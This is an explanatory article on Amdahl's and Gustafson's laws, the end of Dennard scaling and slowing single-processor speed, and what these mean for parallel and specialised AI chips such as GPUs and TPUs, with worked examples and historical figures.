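# Amdahl's law, the slowing of single processors, and the gains AI can draw from parallel and specialised chips

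## Serial work, parallel work and the chips that do them

Amdahl's law describes how much faster a job can finish when more processors share it. It is based on an argument the American computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967. Most jobs contain some steps that have to happen one after another. Extra processors can't speed up those steps, so the time they take limits how much faster the whole job can get. This limit mattered less while each new processor was much faster than the last. Since the mid-2000s single processors have improved slowly, so engineers have sought speed by using many processors at once and by building chips for one kind of task. Artificial intelligence now runs on such chips.

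Painting a room shows why adding workers speeds up a job only so far. Suppose the room needs two coats, each coat takes one painter four hours, and the first coat must dry for four hours before the second goes on. One painter finishes in twelve hours. Four painters cut the brushwork from eight hours to two and finish in six. Forty painters cut it to twelve minutes but still need a little over four hours in total. No crew can finish in under four hours, because extra painters don't make the first coat dry faster.

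Drying takes up a third of the twelve hours that one painter needs for the job. That third is the job's serial fraction, the share of the single-worker time that cannot be divided among workers. Speed-up is the old time divided by the new time, so four painters give a speed-up of two and forty give just under three. Adding more painters cannot raise it above three.

A better tool is limited in the same way. With a spray gun that covers walls ten times as fast as a brush, one painter finishes in four hours and 48 minutes, a speed-up of 2.5. Paint that dries in an hour would shorten the part of the job that neither a larger crew nor a spray gun can. In computing, the serial part shortens mainly when a single processor gets faster, and that improvement has nearly stopped. *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake's survey of current designs, puts the growth in the speed of a single stream of instructions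 at 52% a year in the 1980s and 3% a year by 2018. Speed doubles in about 20 months at the first rate and about 23 years at the second. The question is then how far additional processors, or more specialised ones, can make up for this slowdown.

### Latency and throughput

The answer depends partly on whether one measures latency, the time an operation takes from start to finish, or throughput, the amount of work finished per unit of time.

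Hire ten painters, give each of them a separate room, and they finish ten rooms in twelve hours where one painter finished one. Throughput has risen tenfold. Latency has not moved: anyone waiting for a particular room still waits twelve hours. A customer with ten rooms to paint is delighted, and a customer with one room has gained nothing. The drying takes up as large a share of each room's time as before, but it costs the first customer little, because the amount of work has grown along with the crew. (The computer scientist John Gustafson built a reply to Amdahl on growth of this kind in 1988.)

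### Transistors, cores and clocks

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, tiny switches that are either on or off. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, puts 336 billion of them on its current Rubin processor. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It doubled roughly every two years from the 1960s to the 2010s, according to *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors run faster while the power per unit of chip area stays constant, so the chip can speed up without overheating.

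A core is the part of a processor that carries out a stream of instructions, called a thread. Its circuits work in step with a clock, an electrical signal that ticks billions of times a second. The clock rate is measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of ticks per second. Single-thread performance is the speed at which one core runs one thread, and it depends on the clock rate and how much work the core completes in each tick. Designers increase the work done per tick with circuits that reorder instructions, start early on instructions that will probably be needed, and keep recent data in small, fast memories nearby. If each step of a task needs the result of the step before, the task can run no faster than a single core allows.

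The central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose processor in every computer. Its designers care a great deal about single-thread performance, but CPUs today also have many cores. The EPYC 9996, a server CPU from AMD, has 256, with a normal clock rate of 2.55 GHz and a maximum of 4.1 GHz. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* lists a related model with 64 cores that normally runs at 3.75 GHz and reaches 5 GHz, the highest clock rate on the list. It has a quarter of the cores, but its normal clock rate is 47% higher and its maximum is 22% higher. Clock rate is only part of single-thread performance, but anyone who chooses the smaller chip for a long serial job gives up a lot of parallel capacity for a small gain in serial speed.

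### GPUs and other accelerators

The graphics processing unit, or GPU, began as a chip for drawing three-dimensional scenes. A scene has millions of pixels, and the colour of one rarely depends on the colour of another, so the work divides almost perfectly. In NVIDIA's *Introduction* to programming its GPUs, the company explains the design as a trade. A CPU runs a few tens of threads, each as fast as possible. A GPU runs thousands, each more slowly, for a much greater total. ("A few tens" is low for a large server CPU of 2026; the EPYC 9996 can run 512.)

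The trade works because GPUs use more of their transistors for arithmetic than CPUs do, and fewer for control and fast local memory. One control circuit sends the same instruction to a whole group of threads at once, which leaves room on the chip for more arithmetic units. Fetching data from memory is slow compared with arithmetic, so when one group of threads is waiting for data, the chip switches to another group that is ready. Both methods need a lot of independent work. With a single chain of dependent steps, almost all of the GPU is idle, and the one busy thread runs more slowly than it would on a CPU.

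An accelerator is a chip built to run one class of work faster than a general-purpose processor can. Here that work is the arithmetic of neural networks, and the GPUs used for AI count as accelerators. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is more specialised still. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes it as a core that specialises in multiplying matrices, joined to a stack of fast memory. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two large matrices takes an enormous number of small multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on each other.

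A TPU is built around a grid of 128 by 128 multiply-and-add units, or 256 by 256 in the more recent TPU v6e. Numbers pass from each unit to its neighbours in step with the clock, so the chip does not have to go back to memory for every operation. Very little of the chip is used to control what runs next. In one version, a single small control core directs four of these grids and 2,048 other arithmetic units. This makes the chip efficient but poorly suited to programs in which each step depends on the result of the last.

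### Counting operations and bytes

Engineers count AI computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A chip's peak rate is the number of cores times the clock rate times the operations each core performs per tick. Teaching notes from the University of Washington apply this rule to NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020. It has 432 cores for matrix arithmetic, each performing 512 operations per tick, and its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, which gives a peak of about 312 trillion FLOPs per second. The A100 reaches this rate by doing more than 220,000 operations in every tick, although its clock is only a third as fast as the EPYC's at its maximum.

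Newer chips have also gained speed mainly by adding parallel hardware. NVIDIA's Rubin has 3.5 times the peak rate of the previous generation, Blackwell, and the research firm SemiAnalysis attributes the gain to three changes. The number of processing blocks rose from 160 to 224, a factor of 1.4, the matrix hardware in each block doubled in width, and the clock rate rose by 25%. Multiplied together, these give the 3.5, but only the faster clock would speed up a chain of dependent steps.

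A chip's peak speed also depends on how many bits each number uses, so a quoted peak rate means little without the number format. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 35 quadrillion operations per second with four-bit numbers and 4 quadrillion with sixteen-bit numbers. Low precision harms neural networks much less than it harms most scientific programs, and chip designers have taken advantage of this.

A chip's speed also depends on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read from or write to its memory per second. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* lists NVIDIA's H100, a widely used GPU from 2022, at 989 trillion FLOPs per second on sixteen-bit numbers, with a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. To keep its matrix hardware busy, the H100 therefore has to perform about 295 operations for each byte it moves. Multiplying two large matrices easily meets that condition, because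 the chip reuses each number it fetches many times. Multiplying two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding up the results involves only half an operation per byte, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a real job achieves. The same chapter puts the practical maximum at 80 to 85% of the advertised peak for the H100 and closer to 95% for TPUs. A bad fit between model and chip lowers utilisation further. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model in which one important dimension of the matrices is 64. Recent TPUs work best on multiples of 256, so they fill the rest of the grid with zeros and spend time and power multiplying them.

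### Training a neural network and running it

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, applies a few simpler operations and passes the result to the next layer. A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token.

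Training sets the weights. The computer takes a batch of text, runs it through all the layers in order, and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next. It then works back from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. It adjusts all the weights slightly and starts again with a new batch. The batch size is the number of tokens the computer processes before each update.

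Much of this work can be split across chips. As Peake notes, thousands of tokens go through the same weight matrix at once, and different chips can take different tokens or different pieces of the matrix. The work also has to be split, because there is too much of it for one chip. Peake puts the training of a frontier model at 10^25 multiply-and-add operations, or 2 × 10^25 FLOPs. One H100 running at its peak rate would take about 640 years to do this. Ten thousand would take 23 days if the work divided perfectly and no chip was ever idle.

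Some of the work in training a neural network has to be done in order. A layer cannot process a token until the previous layer has finished with it, the backward pass cannot start until the forward pass has produced an error, and each update starts from the weights set by the previous one. Llama 2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, has 40 layers, so each update takes 80 layer computations in sequence, 40 forward and 40 backward. A training run of 100,000 updates would take eight million in sequence. A larger batch gives more chips work to do during each layer computation, but successive updates still cannot run at the same time.

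Running a trained model is also partly serial. The model can process all the tokens of a user's prompt together, since they are all there from the start. But it produces the answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running through all its layers again to produce the next, a process called decoding. For each new token, the chips must also read all the weights from memory. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a model with 200 billion weights spread over 32 TPUs, where this reading alone takes about 10 milliseconds. A thousand-token answer on that hardware would therefore take at least about 10 seconds, no matter how fast the chips could do the arithmetic.

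Serving many users at once makes better use of the chips, because each weight fetched from memory can then serve all of them. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* calculates the best possible figures for Llama 2-13B on eight TPUs, in a version altered to store less data about the preceding text. With one user, each step takes 4.17 milliseconds and the system produces 240 tokens a second. With eight users, the total rises to 1,429 tokens a second, but each step takes 5.60 milliseconds, so each user receives about 179. With 64 users, the total is 3,757 tokens a second, almost sixteen times the single-user figure, but each user receives 59 and waits about four times as long for an answer as a single user would.

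## Amdahl's argument of 1967 and Gustafson's reply of 1988

In April 1967 four computer designers debated how to build very large computers at a conference in Atlantic City. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, argued for a single fast processor. Daniel Slotnick favoured an array, in which one control unit directs many arithmetic units at once, much as in a GPU. His Illiac IV was to have 256 of these units. Of the other two speakers, one favoured a group of linked computers and the other an array of very simple processors built into memory.

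Computer Design (1967), a trade magazine, reprinted the four papers that December with a table in which each speaker rated all four designs for nine kinds of work, on a scale from "best" to "no reasonable man would consider". On average, the speakers rated Slotnick's array near the bottom for general commercial work, but two of the four thought it the best machine for weather forecasting, which repeats the same calculation at every point of a grid. Amdahl thought the single processor best for all but a few special purposes.

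### Housekeeping and the ceiling it set

In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions computers executed in production work were "data management housekeeping", a share that had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve this housekeeping but was very unlikely to reduce it by a factor of three. The housekeeping also appeared to be sequential, so extra processors would not shorten it.

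From this Amdahl derived a ceiling of five to seven times the sequential rate. The paper doesn't show the steps, but they can be reconstructed. Suppose a job takes 100 time units, 40 of them housekeeping, and the housekeeping is halved to 20. Even if one processor does the housekeeping while others do everything else, the job still takes at least 20 units, so the speed-up is at most five. Cutting the housekeeping to a third instead leaves 13.3 units and a ceiling of 7.5. The other 60 units of work need a processor only three to four and a half times as fast as the one doing the housekeeping, and a faster one would sit idle for part of the time. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed "is wasted unless it is accompanied by achievements in sequential processing rates" of nearly the same size.

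The paper also makes two arguments that people quote less often. One is that physical problems are irregular, with awkward boundaries, uneven materials and effects that spread at different speeds. Amdahl estimated that this would slow an array by a factor of roughly three to ten compared with a tidy textbook problem.

Amdahl's other argument concerns price. Data collected by Kenneth Knight of Stanford suggested that a computer's performance rose with the square of its cost, a pattern called Grosch's law. Twice as much hardware in a single processor should then give four times the performance. Two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and deliver only 1.8 times the performance, because they would interfere with each other. This argument depends on the relation between price and speed in the computers Knight studied, not on the serial fraction.

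The 1967 paper contains no equations and only one figure, as the editors who reprinted it in 2007 remarked. In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), Amdahl recalled showing a formula during the talk but neither publishing nor keeping it. Nobody in the audience challenged it, though some thought his range of up to 50% parallel work was a bit low. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015), Willis Ware named the formula "Amdahl's law" when he included it in a RAND report three years after the talk.

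### The formula

Suppose a job takes one unit of time on one processor, and let s be its serial fraction. With N processors the serial part still takes s, and the rest takes (1 − s)/N at best. That gives:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. N can also stand for how many times faster an accelerator does its share of the work. Amdahl expected about 25% of a typical workload to be overhead and a further 10% of operations to be forced into sequence. With s at roughly 35%, the speed-up cannot exceed about 2.9. Amdahl's accounts differ on whether the array had 16, 32 or 64 arithmetic units, but this makes little difference because the formula gives speed-ups of 2.6, 2.7 and 2.8 respectively.

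Even a small serial fraction, s, wastes a larger share of a machine's capacity as the number of processors, N, grows. If s is 5%, 1,024 processors give a speed-up of about 19.6, and more than 98% of the machine's capacity is wasted. If s is 0.1%, the speed-up is about 506, roughly half the maximum of 1,024. The share of the machine that does useful work is 1/(1 + s(N − 1)), so keeping half of N processors busy requires a serial fraction of about 1/N, or 0.001% for 100,000 chips.

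In the version for Computer Design, Amdahl also asked how many arithmetic units it pays to buy if each costs a quarter as much as the control unit. The number that minimises cost times running time is 2√((1 − s)/s). That is about three units when s is 35%, and it reaches 64 only when s is about 0.1%. Amdahl wrote that very few problems would suit a machine with 64 units.

Sun and Chen (2009) write that worry about Amdahl's law led mainstream companies to build parallel machines with only two to eight processors, while start-ups such as nCUBE and Thinking Machines built machines with hundreds or thousands.

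Amdahl came to think that people had stretched the argument too far, and wrote in 2007 that it "merely described the Illiac IV", a machine with one control unit. In fact the algebra holds for any machine, though the value of s may be very different. If each processor has its own control unit and its own connection to storage, much of what counted as housekeeping in 1967 can run in parallel. According to HPCwire, Amdahl supported machines of this kind in later life and sat on the technical advisory board of a company that developed them.

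### Gustafson's reply

In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could make a practical program run more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on a single processor. Denning (1988) points out in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that a limit of 200 amounts to assuming that at least half a percent of every practical program is sequential. John Gustafson, Gary Montry and Robert Benner of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, collected the money in March 1988. They used an nCUBE machine with 1,024 processors, each with its own half megabyte of memory.

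Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected to the formula's unstated assumption that the job stays the same size. Outside academic research, Gustafson wrote, almost nobody runs a fixed problem on more and more processors. Engineers with a bigger machine use a finer grid or a more detailed model, until the run again takes as long as they are willing to wait. Serial work, such as loading the program and reading input, still takes about the same time, while the parallel part grows with the machine.

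This suggests measuring speed-up from the other end. Let the run on the parallel machine take one unit of time, and let s' be the share of that run spent on serial work. A single processor doing the same enlarged job would spend s' on the serial part and N(1 − s') on the rest, so:

scaled speed-up = s' + N(1 − s') = N − s'(N − 1)

Gustafson credits the formula to a Sandia colleague, E. Barsis. If s' is 5%, then 1,024 processors give a scaled speed-up of about 973. Each extra processor adds 1 − s' to the speed-up, so the formula sets no upper limit.

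Gustafson, Montry and Benner reported the measurements in a longer paper, *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (1988). They tested three programs, which simulated waves passing an obstacle, an unstable flow of gas and a beam bending under a load. They measured each program's speed-up on a problem small enough for one processor and on a problem 1,024 times as large.

| Program | Speed-up, same problem | s | Speed-up, enlarged problem | s' |
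|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 637 | 0.06% | 1,020 | 0.34% |
| Gas flow | 519 | 0.1% | 1,009 | 1.3% |
| Beam | 502 | 0.1% | 1,019 | 0.5% |

Large speedups are harder to reach when the problem stays the same, and all three same-problem figures are more than twice what Karp had asked for. They are strong evidence against the claim that practical programs always contain several percent of serial work.

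The figures for the enlarged problems use calculated single-processor times, because the large jobs would not have fitted in one processor's memory. The group measured how long the processors spent waiting, communicating or doing redundant work, and derived the single-processor times from that. For the wave program, the calculated time was about 13.1 million seconds, or five months, against 3.6 hours on the full machine.

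The larger jobs also did not quite give users more detail for the same wait, because larger grids in the wave and beam programs require more steps that must run one after another. The large wave simulation had a grid 32 times finer in each direction. A finer grid needs shorter time steps, but the group kept the number of steps constant, so the run covered only 1/32 of the physical time. Covering all of it would take 32 times as many steps and lengthen the run from 3.6 hours to nearly five days. The beam program repeats a calculation until the answer settles, and larger grids need more repetitions. Its small job took four and a half hours on one processor. The large one would have taken more than a week on all 1,024, and the group did not run it to the end.

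### Two serial fractions, one law

Newspapers reported that Sandia had disproved a basic law of computing. Denning, a computer scientist at a NASA research institute, replied that researchers in the field were not surprised and that both kinds of speed-up follow from Amdahl's law under different assumptions about the size of the problem.

The confusion came from using one name for two quantities. Gustafson gave the serial fraction of the three programs as 0.4 to 0.8%, and asked how they could run over a thousand times faster when Amdahl's argument predicted otherwise. Amdahl's formula turns those percentages into speed-ups of only about 200 and 110. But the percentages fit the measurements only if they are shares of the time on the parallel machine (s'), whereas Amdahl's s is a share of the time on one processor. The scaled formula turns 0.4% and 0.8% into speed-ups of 1,020 and 1,016, which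 is what Sandia measured.

Converting one fraction into the other takes one line. The enlarged job would take s' + N(1 − s') on a single processor, and s' of that is serial, so:

s = s' / (s' + N(1 − s'))

With s' at 5% and 1,024 processors, s is 0.05 divided by 973, or about 0.005%. Amdahl's formula then also gives a speed-up of 973, and the two formulas agree for every s' and N. Enlarging the problem increases the speed-up because it reduces s. For the large wave job, Gustafson and colleagues put s at about 0.0003%.

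Denning shows how far apart the two measures can be for a single program. Suppose each processor updates its piece of a grid and then exchanges messages with its neighbours. When a piece fills a processor's memory, the arithmetic takes 200 times as long as the messages. If one such piece is divided among more and more processors, the arithmetic takes less time but the messages take as long as before, so the speed-up can never exceed 200. On 1,024 processors it is 167. If every processor has a full piece instead, the scaled speed-up on N processors is N/1.005, which is 1,019 for 1,024 processors. That is level with Sandia's best results, although the program could never have won Karp's $100.

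### What both formulas leave out

Both formulas divide work into steps that must run alone and steps that any number of processors can share. Much real work lies in between, and can keep four processors busy but not forty. A more exact description lists every step and marks which steps need the results of which others. The number of steps is the job's work, and the longest chain of dependent steps is its span. On N processors the job takes at least the work divided by N, and at least the span. *Performance Metrics*, a set of lecture slides by Wenzel (2020), gives an example with 18 steps and a longest chain of nine, so no machine can run it more than twice as fast as a single processor. If no processor sits idle while a step is ready to run, a job is guaranteed to finish within the work divided by N plus the span.

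The span depends on the method as well as the problem. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes a chain of 1,023 additions, but adding them in pairs, then adding the pair totals in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds. The Sandia group used the same idea to load a program onto 512 processors, with each processor that had a copy passing it on to others. Loading took 1.33 seconds instead of the 61 that someone measuring the old version would have counted as serial work.

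Both formulas also omit communication between processors. Teaching slides from Colorado State University (2019) add a term to the running time for this overhead, which may grow with the number of processors, and note that both laws overestimate the speed-up by leaving it out. Starting a message on Sandia's machine took 0.35 milliseconds, long enough for 25 to 50 arithmetic operations. When the group spread a problem sized for one processor over all 1,024, each processor did about six milliseconds of arithmetic between exchanges that took about four milliseconds.

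If the overhead grows with N, adding processors eventually makes the job slower. For example, if a job has s = 0.1% and each processor adds coordination time equal to a millionth of the single-processor time, the speed-up peaks at about 333 with 1,000 processors. With 4,000 it falls to about 190, while Amdahl's formula gives 800.

It is hard to find a program's serial fraction by reading its code, especially when overhead is mixed in. Karp, the man with the $100, and Horace Flatt proposed in *Measuring parallel processor performance* (1990) to work it out from the measured speed-up S. Solving Amdahl's formula for s gives:

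e = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

One computes e for several values of N. Lecture slides from HPI, a German computer science institute, give the usual interpretation, which is that the program has an overhead problem if e grows with N. If e stays constant, the program behaves as if a fixed share of it were serial.

The Sandia beam program, run on the same problem throughout, had speed-ups of 59.8, 203 and 502 on 64, 256 and 1,024 processors. These give nearly constant values of e, the Karp–Flatt number, of 0.11%, 0.10% and 0.10%. But very little of that 0.1% was serial work in Amdahl's sense. The run on 1,024 processors took 32.4 seconds, where perfect division would have taken 15.9. Communication took 10.9 seconds, arithmetic that the processors duplicated to avoid sending messages took 3.4, and loading and start-up took about two. The Karp–Flatt number helps predict how a larger machine would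 perform, but engineers need a breakdown like Sandia's to find out what to fix.

### More detail or an earlier answer

How much a job grows with the machine is a further assumption. Amdahl's formula has it not growing at all, and Gustafson's has the parallel work growing in exact proportion to the number of processors. Xian-He Sun and Lionel Ni proposed a more general law in 1990, in which the job grows until it fills the memory. Let G be the factor by which the parallel work grows when N processors bring N times as much memory, and let s be the serial fraction of the original job on one processor. Then:

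speed-up = (s + (1 − s)G) / (s + (1 − s)G/N)

Setting G to 1 gives Amdahl's formula, and setting it to N gives Gustafson's. G can also be larger than N. Solving a dense system of n equations takes memory in proportion to n² and arithmetic in proportion to n³, so with 1,024 times the memory, n can be 32 times as large and the arithmetic grows 32,768 times. If s is 5%, the speed-up is about 1,022, which is almost perfect. But the machine needs about 30 times as long to finish as one processor needed for the original system, so someone with a deadline has to solve a smaller system than the memory can hold.

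Speed-up also counts operations, which users don't want for their own sake. Denning describes a method whose work rises with the square of the problem's size, so a problem twice as large needs four times as many processors to finish in the same time. The wave simulation scales worse, because halving the grid spacing takes four times as many points and twice as many time steps. Even with four times the processors, a run with twice the detail takes twice as long.

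The algebra was settled in 1988, but it doesn't determine whether the person paying for a job would get more value from a larger one or wants the same answer sooner. A weather service with a fixed deadline can use extra processors to refine tomorrow's forecast, as long as the extra time steps still fit before the deadline. In AI, a developer can use extra chips to train a model on more text or to train a larger network, and gains if the model improves enough to justify the cost. A user waiting for a thousand-token answer has a job of fixed size, so Amdahl's law limits how much extra chips can speed it up.

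## The rise and slowing of single processors, 1974 to the mid-2000s

For about thirty years, anyone who wanted a fixed job done sooner could wait for the next processor, which was easier than dividing the job among several. Old programs, including their serial steps, ran faster on the new processor without rewriting. When single processors improved by 52% a year, they became ten times as fast in five and a half years. At that rate, a parallel machine that ran a program three times as fast as the best single processor lost its lead in about two years and eight months, which left little time to adapt software to it and profit from the work.

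Single processors improved this quickly because smaller transistors switched faster and because designers found ways to run several instructions of one program at once. Both methods became harder to sustain in the same few years.

### Dennard's rules

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for making transistors smaller. A transistor's behaviour changes predictably if its voltages shrink along with its dimensions (National Research Council, *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing*, 2012).

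A transistor has a gate, separated by a thin insulating layer from a channel that carries current. A voltage on the gate produces an electric field, which lets current flow through the channel. Suppose engineers divide the length, the width, the thickness of the insulator and the voltage all by a factor k. The field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same. The other quantities follow:

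- Capacitance, the charge the gate holds per volt, falls by k. The gate's area shrinks by k², but the thinner insulator makes up for part of that.
- The current through the channel also falls by k.
- Delay is the charge needed to switch the transistor divided by the current that supplies it. The charge falls by k² and the current by k, so the delay falls by k and the clock can run k times as fast.
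- Power per transistor is voltage times current, so it falls by k².
- The number of transistors per unit of area rises by k², and power per unit of area does not change.

For one generation of chips, k was typically about 1.4. At that value, each side of a transistor shrinks to 71% of its old length, almost twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each switches 1.4 times as often. The chip can therefore do about 2.7 times as much switching per second for the same power. Over five generations, or roughly ten years, its switching capacity grows by a factor of about 155 with no increase in heat.

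### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a level called the threshold voltage. Below the threshold, some current still flows. It falls by a factor of ten for roughly every 60 to 100 millivolts the gate voltage drops. The lower end of that range depends on temperature, so making the transistor smaller can't reduce it.

Dennard's rules require the threshold to fall along with the other voltages. If it starts at 0.4 volts and k is 1.4, it drops by 114 millivolts. Leakage through a switched-off transistor rises tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold drops, so it rises about fourteenfold in this case. That did little harm while leakage was a tiny part of a chip's power, but after several generations it had grown enough that engineers had to stop lowering the threshold. They then could not lower the supply voltage much either, because a transistor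 becomes slow when its supply is only slightly above its threshold. Rambus, a company that designs memory technology, says chips can no longer gain speed at constant power because these two voltages stopped falling.

Florida State University's *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1*, a set of lecture slides, gives the formula for the power a chip spends on switching. It is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage times the frequency. Applied to one generation with k = 1.4, the formula gives these results:

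| Multiplied by | Dennard's rules | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times as fast | Voltage fixed, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Power per area | 1.00 | 1.96 | 1.40 |

With the voltage fixed, raising the clock as before nearly doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Even with an unchanged clock, a chip full of busy transistors gives off 40% more heat than its predecessor. The gain in switching per watt falls from 2.7 times per generation to 1.4. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC gave similar figures from practice, 2.8 times while voltages were falling and about 1.3 since.

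Designers had also been raising clock rates faster than Dennard's rules allow. Those rules imply 18% a year (a factor of 1.4 every two years), but clock rates rose by almost 40% a year between 1986 and 2003, according to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the opening chapter of the standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson. Much of the difference came from splitting each instruction into more, shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each tick. Chips therefore used more and more power even while voltages were still falling. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reported that power had reached a level at which a faster clock was hard to justify economically, and that clock rates might even fall.

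### Intel's cancelled processors

Intel pursued high clock rates further than most. KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, an online chapter on the period, records that Shekhar Borkar warned in 1999 that rising clock rates were pushing heat per unit of area past manageable limits. The following year Intel introduced NetBurst, the design behind its Pentium 4 processor, which split instructions into an unusually large number of steps. On 7 May 2004 Ashlee Vance of *The Register* reported that Intel had cancelled the next two processors in the line, Tejas for desktop computers and Jayhawk for servers. Intel turned to chips with two cores, and it never sold a Pentium 4 with a clock rate above 3.8 GHz.

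Other makers' clock rates also stalled, which is stronger evidence of a general slowdown than one cancelled product, since companies cancel products for many reasons. In conference slides, Thompson (2020) extends the old trend to show how much was lost. A typical processor ran at 25 MHz in 1985 and 3 GHz in 2002, a rise of about 33% a year. At that pace, a 2018 processor would have run at about 270 GHz, but the actual one had six cores running at 4 GHz.

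Writers date the end of Dennard scaling anywhere from 2003 to 2012. The textbook says that its end limited performance from 2003, while measurements of power per square millimetre show the scaling weakening from about 2007 and almost gone by 2012. Both can be right, because voltages levelled off gradually and the fastest chips reached the limit first.

### Running several instructions at once

In slides for a talk on specialised chips, Hennessy says that early microprocessors took between four and ten clock ticks per instruction, while a modern core can finish four or more instructions per tick. He puts this gain at a factor of 10 to 20. Over the same period, clock speeds rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, a factor of more than a thousand.

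Part of the method is the pipeline, which works like an assembly line. While the core does the arithmetic for one instruction, it decodes the next and fetches the one after that. A core can also have several sets of arithmetic circuits and start several instructions in the same tick, as long as none depends on another's result. If a program computes a = b + c, then d = e + f, then g = a × d, the two additions can run together, but the multiplication has to wait for both. This is a much smaller version of the chain of dependent steps in the previous section, and a core that can start more instructions per tick cannot shorten it.

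Branches, the points where a program goes one way or another depending on an earlier result, are a further obstacle. About one instruction in four is a branch, so a core with a 15-stage pipeline that starts four instructions per tick can have 60 instructions in progress, about 15 of them branches. The earlier results usually aren't ready yet, so the core predicts which way each branch will go and carries on. If each prediction is right 95% of the time, all 15 are right only 46% of the time. For all 15 to be right 90% of the time, each prediction must be 99.3% accurate, and few general-purpose programs are that predictable.

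When a core predicts a branch wrongly, it discards the work that followed the prediction and starts again from the branch. One Intel Core i7 running standard test programs wasted an average of 19% of its instructions this way. A core twice as wide would have 30 unresolved branches at once, and even if it predicted each with 99.3% accuracy, it would get all of them right only 81% of the time.

The circuits that predict, reorder and track instructions also take up space. In Intel's Skylake core of 2015, control occupies 30% of the area and arithmetic 21%. This was a reasonable use of transistors while each generation doubled their number without using more power. Once power became the limit, every discarded instruction used energy that could have gone to useful work, and designers had less reason to make cores wider.

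### The record of single-thread performance

Hennessy and Patterson's textbook tracks single-processor speed with SPEC, a set of real programs that the industry uses as a benchmark. These are its yearly growth rates:

| Period | Performance | Clock rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | under 2% |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | under 2% |
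| 2015–2018 | 3.5% | under 2% |

The rates after 2007 may overstate how fast single processors improved. Hennessy and Patterson point out that the fastest results from then on came from software that automatically spread parts of the test over several cores, usually four. They attribute the slowdown after 2011 partly to Amdahl's law, which limits the speedup from those extra cores.

Clock rates are still nearly flat. *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (jia.je, 2026) reports tests on a Core i9-14900K, an Intel desktop processor from 2023. Its maximum is 6.0 GHz, twice Thompson's figure for 2002, but only one core could hold that speed, and it sometimes dropped to 4.7 GHz after running for a while, so the tests used 5.7 GHz. SPEC (2026), the organisation that runs the benchmark, lists Apple's M5 Pro, a laptop chip released in March 2026, at about 4.6 GHz.

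Performance has grown faster than clock rates, and faster than 3.5% a year. Notebookcheck compares single-core scores on Geekbench 6, a popular benchmark for personal computers. AMD's scores rose from 1,245 points for the Ryzen 7 1800X in 2017 to 3,669 for the Ryzen 9 9950X in 2024, or about 16% a year. Apple's chips improved by 338% between 2016 and 2024, or about 20% a year, and the work they did per clock tick rose by 129%. According to PC Gamer's *Apple announces new M5 chip with double the per-core performance*, the M5 is about twice as fast per core as the M1 of five years earlier, a gain of 15% a year. Tom's Hardware's *Apple's 18-core M5 Max destroys 96-core Ryzen Threadripper Pro 9995WX in Geekbench* reports a score of 4,353 for the M5 Max, 19% more than the Ryzen 9 9950X.

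These comparisons favour AMD and Apple. AMD was behind Intel in single-thread speed in 2017, so its gain was partly catching up. The Ryzen 9 in the comparison ran at 5.9 GHz, above its official maximum of 5.7. Apple's series starts with a phone chip and ends with one for tablets and laptops, which can use more power. But these advantages can hardly account for the difference between 15% and 3.5%. The 3.5% figure covers only a few years, when Intel dominated the market and was having trouble moving to its next manufacturing process. The rate of 3% a year that Peake's survey gives for 2018 reflects the same low point, not the current trend.

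Even so, the slowdown since 2003 has persisted. A serial step runs twice as fast after five years of 15% annual improvement, compared with eight times as fast had the rate stayed at 52%. This doubling is roughly all the gain to expect from five years of better cores for a job whose parallel part already has all the processors it can use.

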